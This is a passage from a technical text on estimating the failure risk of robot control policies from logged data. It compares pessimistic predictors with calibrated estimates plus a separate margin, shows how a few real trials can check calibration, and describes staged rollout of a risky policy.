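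Pessimism is worth building into the predictor when a planner or training algorithm will use it. Optimisation tends to select actions whose risk the model underestimates, so even errors that average to zero lead to dangerous choices. A penalty that grows as data become sparser counteracts this where the errors arise, which a fixed margin on the final estimate can't do. A missed crash is also usually much worse than an unnecessary detour.

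The case for calibrated estimates with a separate margin is stronger when we are judging a finished policy. We can compare a calibrated estimate with outcomes, correct it when it is wrong, and multiply it by the cost of a failure. Built-in pessimism compounds over an episode. Adding 0.01 to the walking robot's hazard of 0.001 raises its risk over 100 steps from 9.5% to 67%. Pessimism can also make the total cost look lower by ending simulated episodes too soon, as shown earlier.

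Reporting the margin separately also shows why a risk figure is high. Suppose policy A has a well-supported risk of 5%, while policy B has an estimated risk of 1% that could be as high as 11% because the log barely covers it. A pessimistic predictor reports 5% and 11%, so B looks worse. Separate figures for the estimate and margin show that B might be much safer and that a few trials could be worthwhile. Disagreement is useful in the same way. If 2% of rollouts end in a fall within states the log covers well and another 30% leave those states, the estimated risk is between 2% and 32%, provided the model's predictions in the well-covered states are right.

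### What a few trials can add

A few real trials can expose a large error in predicted risk. The predictor that outputs 0.001 everywhere implies a 9.5% risk of falling per episode for the running policy. If that were right, the chance of three or more falls in five trials would be under 1%. The policy's true risk is 93%, so at least four of the five trials will probably end in a fall.

*Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025), a paper on evaluating language models, makes this a routine check by testing, for each new policy, whether the average difference between outcome and prediction is zero. If it isn't, the evaluator should recalibrate or decline to state a level. The final interval must also include the uncertainty of a correction based on so little data. For example, if 20 trials, each with a predicted risk of 2%, produce four failures, the predicted total of 0.4 is clearly too low, but the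 right correction could be anything from about 3-fold to 26-fold.

Passing the check is much weaker evidence than failing it. By the 3/n rule, 20 trials without a failure are still compatible with a failure rate of up to about 15%. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* builds this asymmetry into its test, which can certify that a calibration has failed but never that it is good.

Trials also provide information that doesn't depend on seeing a failure. Five trials of the running policy last about 180 steps in total, and about half of those steps are running, compared with 1% in the log. This is enough to estimate the weights roughly. With those weights, the running falls in the log give a hazard close to 0.0255. We can also test the dynamics model at every step by comparing its predicted next state with the real one.

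If the risk of harm is too high to run the target policy directly, its developers can approach it in stages. A version that runs 5% of the time has a hazard of 0.003. The largest weight is then 5 and the log's effective size is 86% of its full size, so the estimate is well supported before anyone starts the robot. Recordings from that version contain five times the original share of running, so they can support an estimate for a version that runs more. Bharadhwaj and colleagues apply the same principle when they limit each policy update. Developers should choose early stages in which a fall does little damage, because the later estimates depend on some falls being recorded.
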